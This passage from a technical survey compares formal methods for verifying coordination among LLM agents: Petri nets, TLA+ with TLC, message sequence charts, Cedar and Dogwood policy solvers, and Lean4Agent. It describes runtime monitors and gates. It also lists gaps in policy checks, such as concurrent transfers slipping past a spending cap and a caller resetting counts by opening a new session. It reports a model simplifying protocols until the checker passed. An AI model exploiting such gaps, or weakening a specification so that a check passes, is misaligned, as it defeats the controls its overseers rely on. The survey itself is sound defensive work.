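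*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write and repair such programs. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them, with the kinds of message each channel may carry. It then writes a PlusCal process for each agent. TLC searches every order of steps and every choice, by default with at most three messages in a channel. It looks for deadlocks, locks held by two agents at once, and locks still held or messages still unread at the end. If TLC finds a fault, the model receives the steps that led to it and edits the processes.

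The benchmark has 48 tasks in 16 families, from shared codebases to drug discovery, with three to seven agents each. All 48 programs eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Programs for 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 hard ones. TLC took less than 60 seconds on each program, including the largest, which had 7.7 million states.

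All nine tasks that involved only locks passed at the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers. The faults came from messages combined with retries, branches or handshakes. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, and two patterns account for 13 of these:

- In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped too early. In a simplified example from Xia and colleagues, a reviewer stops after three approvals, but a developer whose build fails needs another review and waits forever. A net finds this fault too, because the request stays in a mailbox that nobody will read.
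- In seven cases, an agent committed itself to waiting for one message before it was known which message would arrive. In a net, this happens only if the designer draws the choice as a separate transition, since a receiving transition is not enabled until its message is there.

TLC reports a fault if a channel exceeds its limit of three messages, but the fault doesn't show whether the channel just needs room for a fourth message or grows forever. A coverability tree would show which of these is true.

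TraceFix also doesn't check that runs end, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times. TraceFix would therefore pass the 47,000-dollar loop. In a Petri net, checking whether every run can still finish catches that loop but allows repeated rejections. TLA+ can't state this check directly, because its formulas describe single runs, not the other ways a run could have continued.

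### Why verified agents still got stuck

Xia and colleagues then ran the agents 3,456 times, with four runtimes, two models and up to two injected faults per run. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per runtime. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Runtime | How it coordinates the agents | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|
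| Monitored | Verified process in each prompt, and a monitor rejects undeclared channels, locks and messages | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Prompt only | The same prompts and tools without that monitor | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Mediator | A program carries out all lock and message operations for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Chat only | The agents talk in a shared chat room | 32.6% | 29.3% |

These runs compare runtimes, so they don't isolate the effect of verification. A separate experiment isolated it with 270 runs on 15 tasks, all using the monitored runtime. Each task had one protocol that had passed TLC and one that had not. Verification cut the rate of deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised the average share of objectives met from 72.6% to 82.1%.

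The rate stayed above zero mainly because the agents never ran the program that TLC had checked. They only had it as text in their prompts, and the monitor does not enforce the order of steps. For example, the repaired protocol might tell both agents to take the repository lock first. If B takes the staging server first anyway, the monitor allows it because both locks are on its list, and the old deadlock can happen again.

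Some repairs also made the model less faithful to the task. Five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that ran out of time, and some of these repairs simplified retries or branches until TLC could finish, so TLC verified a simpler protocol than the task required. In the 270-run experiment, verification clearly helped on tasks whose original fault was a deadlock, but results were mixed on tasks where the search had timed out.

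Replacing TLA+ with a Petri net would not have solved either problem. A gate like Gu and Zhu's would help by refusing B's wrong first step, which the marking does not enable. Xia and colleagues suggest something similar, a runtime counter that tracks each agent's current step. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A gate whose net lacks branches for failed calls would probably have the same problem.

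Enforcement mattered more with a weaker model. When gpt-5-nano replaced gpt-5-mini, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitored and mediator runtimes, and by 30 to 36 points with the other two.

### Message sequence charts

A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) turns this notation into a programming language, implemented as ZipperGen. The developer writes one program for all the agents together, and ZipperGen derives each agent's program from it.

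The derived programs cannot deadlock over messages. One statement creates both the send and the receive, so no agent waits for a message that nobody will send. Each branch or loop belongs to one agent, and ZipperGen adds messages that tell the others what that agent decided. Bollig and colleagues prove that every partial run can extend to a complete one, and the proof assistant Lean 4 has checked their proofs. This resembles the requirement that a net must always be able to reach an intended end. Every loop in the language has an exit, so a developer cannot write the 47,000-dollar loop, but the agent that owns a loop may never choose to leave it.

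The guarantee needs no search, so it holds for any number of agents. It also holds when a language model writes the workflow during a run, as long as the syntax and types are valid. This is an advantage over a Petri net, which the runtime would have to build and test before the first step.

The language has no locks, so the two agents have to take theirs through tool calls. Without the variable declarations, one round looks like this:

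```
act A : repo    = take_repo()
act A : staging = take_staging()
act A : done    = release_both()
act B : staging = take_staging()
act B : repo    = take_repo()
act B : done    = release_both()
```

A's lines come first, but no message connects the two agents, so they run at the same time and can block each other as before. Neither agent's second call then returns. The program still counts as free of deadlock by the definition that Bollig and colleagues use, because that definition treats each call as a single event that always completes. For the same reason, the definition doesn't account for a tool that hangs or a human who never answers.

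The developer can fix this by inserting one line, `msg A(done) -> B(a_done)`, after A's third line, so that B starts only once A has finished. But A then always goes first, whereas a monitor place lets either agent go first. The language has no statement for receiving from whichever agent sends first, so it can't easily express a lock that goes to the first agent to ask. It also doesn't limit how many messages a channel can hold, so a backlog can grow if one agent sends faster than another reads. This method seems best for handovers, reviews and votes, where agents mostly wait for one another's messages.

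### Solver-based proofs about policies

An access policy states which requests an agent may make. A solver looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, or proves that none exist. To check a policy, the designer uses the solver to search for a request that the policy permits but shouldn't. If the solver proves there is none, the proof covers every possible argument, including every account number and amount. With a place/transition net, the designer would first have to sort these values into a few classes.

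NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes and checks their outgoing requests against a policy. NVIDIA presents OpenShell's prover, which uses the solver Z3, as a way to verify the permissions a policy grants. It checks, for example, whether data can leave the sandbox and whether an agent that should only read can also write. OpenShell is adopting Cedar, a policy language from AWS. One reason given in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a new policy permits something the old one did not.

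AWS applies the same kind of reasoning to its own agent service, which flags policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Its newer service, Greenlight, turns a company's written rules into enforceable ones. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. It was still in preview in December 2026. Google released a similar tool for its Common Expression Language in August (Google, *Securing the agentic era*, 2026).

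Proofs about Cedar policies don't cover the order of actions or how many times an approval is used. Cedar returns the same decision for the same request whatever happened before, so it can't limit an approval to one deployment. Proofs about the policy can't reveal the two-agent deadlock either, because the policy permits every request the agents make.

AWS's language Dogwood adds conditions that Cedar lacks. A rule can require a particular earlier call, or limit the number of calls or a cumulative amount. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that Cedar's analysis tools don't support the new conditions. The policy engine evaluates them during the run, without prior proof that the rule does what its author intended.

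Such rules are easy to get wrong when agents act at the same time. In an example from AWS, a rule caps total transfers at 5,000 dollars by adding up the responses to earlier transfers. Three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive before any has finished, and all three go through. Adding up the requests instead stops the third. The single-use approval in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* appears to have the same weakness. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval, so two transfers requested together would both pass.

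The rules have other limits. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history belongs to a session whose identifier the caller supplies, so a caller can restart a count by opening a new session. Conditions can cover only the previous 24 hours. AWS's example of mutual exclusion blocks one action for two minutes after a request for the other, so the two can overlap if the first call takes longer than that. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap includes rules for locks and for handovers between agents.

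### Lean proofs and fixed building blocks

Lean is software that checks every step of a proof written by a person or a program. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check an agent's workflow in three layers. The first finds structural mistakes, such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written. The second gives every step a contract, which states what the step needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks that the contracts of earlier steps cover everything a later step needs. The third layer examines a finished run and finds the step that broke its contract.

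The second layer assumes that a language model can fulfil a step's contract whenever the step gets what it needs. A language model also writes each contract from the step's instructions. A pass therefore means the workflow is consistent according to these contracts. The third layer exists because, in a real run, the model may fail to fulfil a contract even when the step gets what it needs.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the checks did 14.80% better than failing ones on the programming problems and 9.07% better on the questions, an average of 11.94%. Revising workflows after unsuccessful runs improved the programming results by a further 7.47%. Workflows that pass may also be better written in other ways, so the checked properties may not explain the whole difference. Still, the contracts describe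 content that plain Petri net tokens leave out, such as whether a result has the fields the next step needs.

The workflows consist of sequences, branches and loops, and the library does not model two agents competing for a lock. Lean can express this, but someone would have to define locks and interleavings and then prove that the agents can't get stuck. A Petri net tool can check whether the agents get stuck in the two-agent example without the designer having to write a proof.

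A much simpler approach is to build workflows only from four fixed blocks: a sequence, a choice, a fork with a matching join, and a loop with an exit. Each block has one entry and one exit, and nesting them gives a sound workflow net without further analysis. This guarantee fails once the blocks share resources. If A and B run in two branches of a fork and take their locks in opposite orders, they can still deadlock.

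### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods on questions from earlier sections. The column for policy solvers refers to proofs made beforehand, without Dogwood's runtime conditions.

| Can the method check whether … | Place/transition net | TLA+ with TLC | Message sequence charts | Policy solver | Lean4Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agents can wait in a circle for locks? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
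| an agent can wait for a message nobody sends? | yes | yes | the language prevents it | no | no |
| one approval can serve twice? | yes | yes | the program fixes the order | no | no |
| a backlog can grow without limit? | yes | only up to a set limit | no | no | no |
| the policy allows a call's arguments? | for a few classes | for a few values | no | for all values | no |
| a step gets the input it needs? | only whether it exists | if the designer models it | only its type | no | yes |

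For agents that share locks, budgets and approvals, the choice is mainly between a net and TLA+. Nets have counting built in, and their structural tests work without listing states. The proof that deployments never outnumber approvals holds for any number of approvals, whereas TLC, the TLA+ model checker, checks only the numbers the designer gives it. The designer can also calculate a repair to a net using the formula for a monitor place. In TraceFix, a language model had to find each repair by trial and error, though it never needed more than four attempts.

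TLA+ handles data, agents' identities and ordered messages without the extra places a plain Petri net would need. This is a big advantage if other deployments resemble TraceFix's tasks, where the faults came from messages and never from locks alone. PlusCal will look familiar to most programmers, and its `await` statements are easier to review than a long table of arcs.

None of these studies runs a Petri net analyser on the same agents as its own method, so we can't tell from their results which method finds more faults or takes less work. Comparing published state counts doesn't help. TraceFix's program for seven dining philosophers has about 867,000 states, while a net with three transitions per philosopher has 478 markings. The difference probably comes from how finely each model divides the steps, since the two-agent example has six states in both notations. TraceFix's tasks would suit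 a fair test because each one already lists its agents, locks, counters and channels, which are easy to represent as places. The protocols that TLC rejected would provide realistic faults.

Until someone runs such a test, teams can reasonably choose based on the skills they already have. A team that knows TLA+ should probably use it, and check separately that every run can still finish. A Petri net is the better choice when most rules concern counts, when a mailbox has no fixed limit, or when the runtime will use the net's marking to decide which calls to allow. In either case, it is worth adding a policy solver to check call arguments, which both models simplify.
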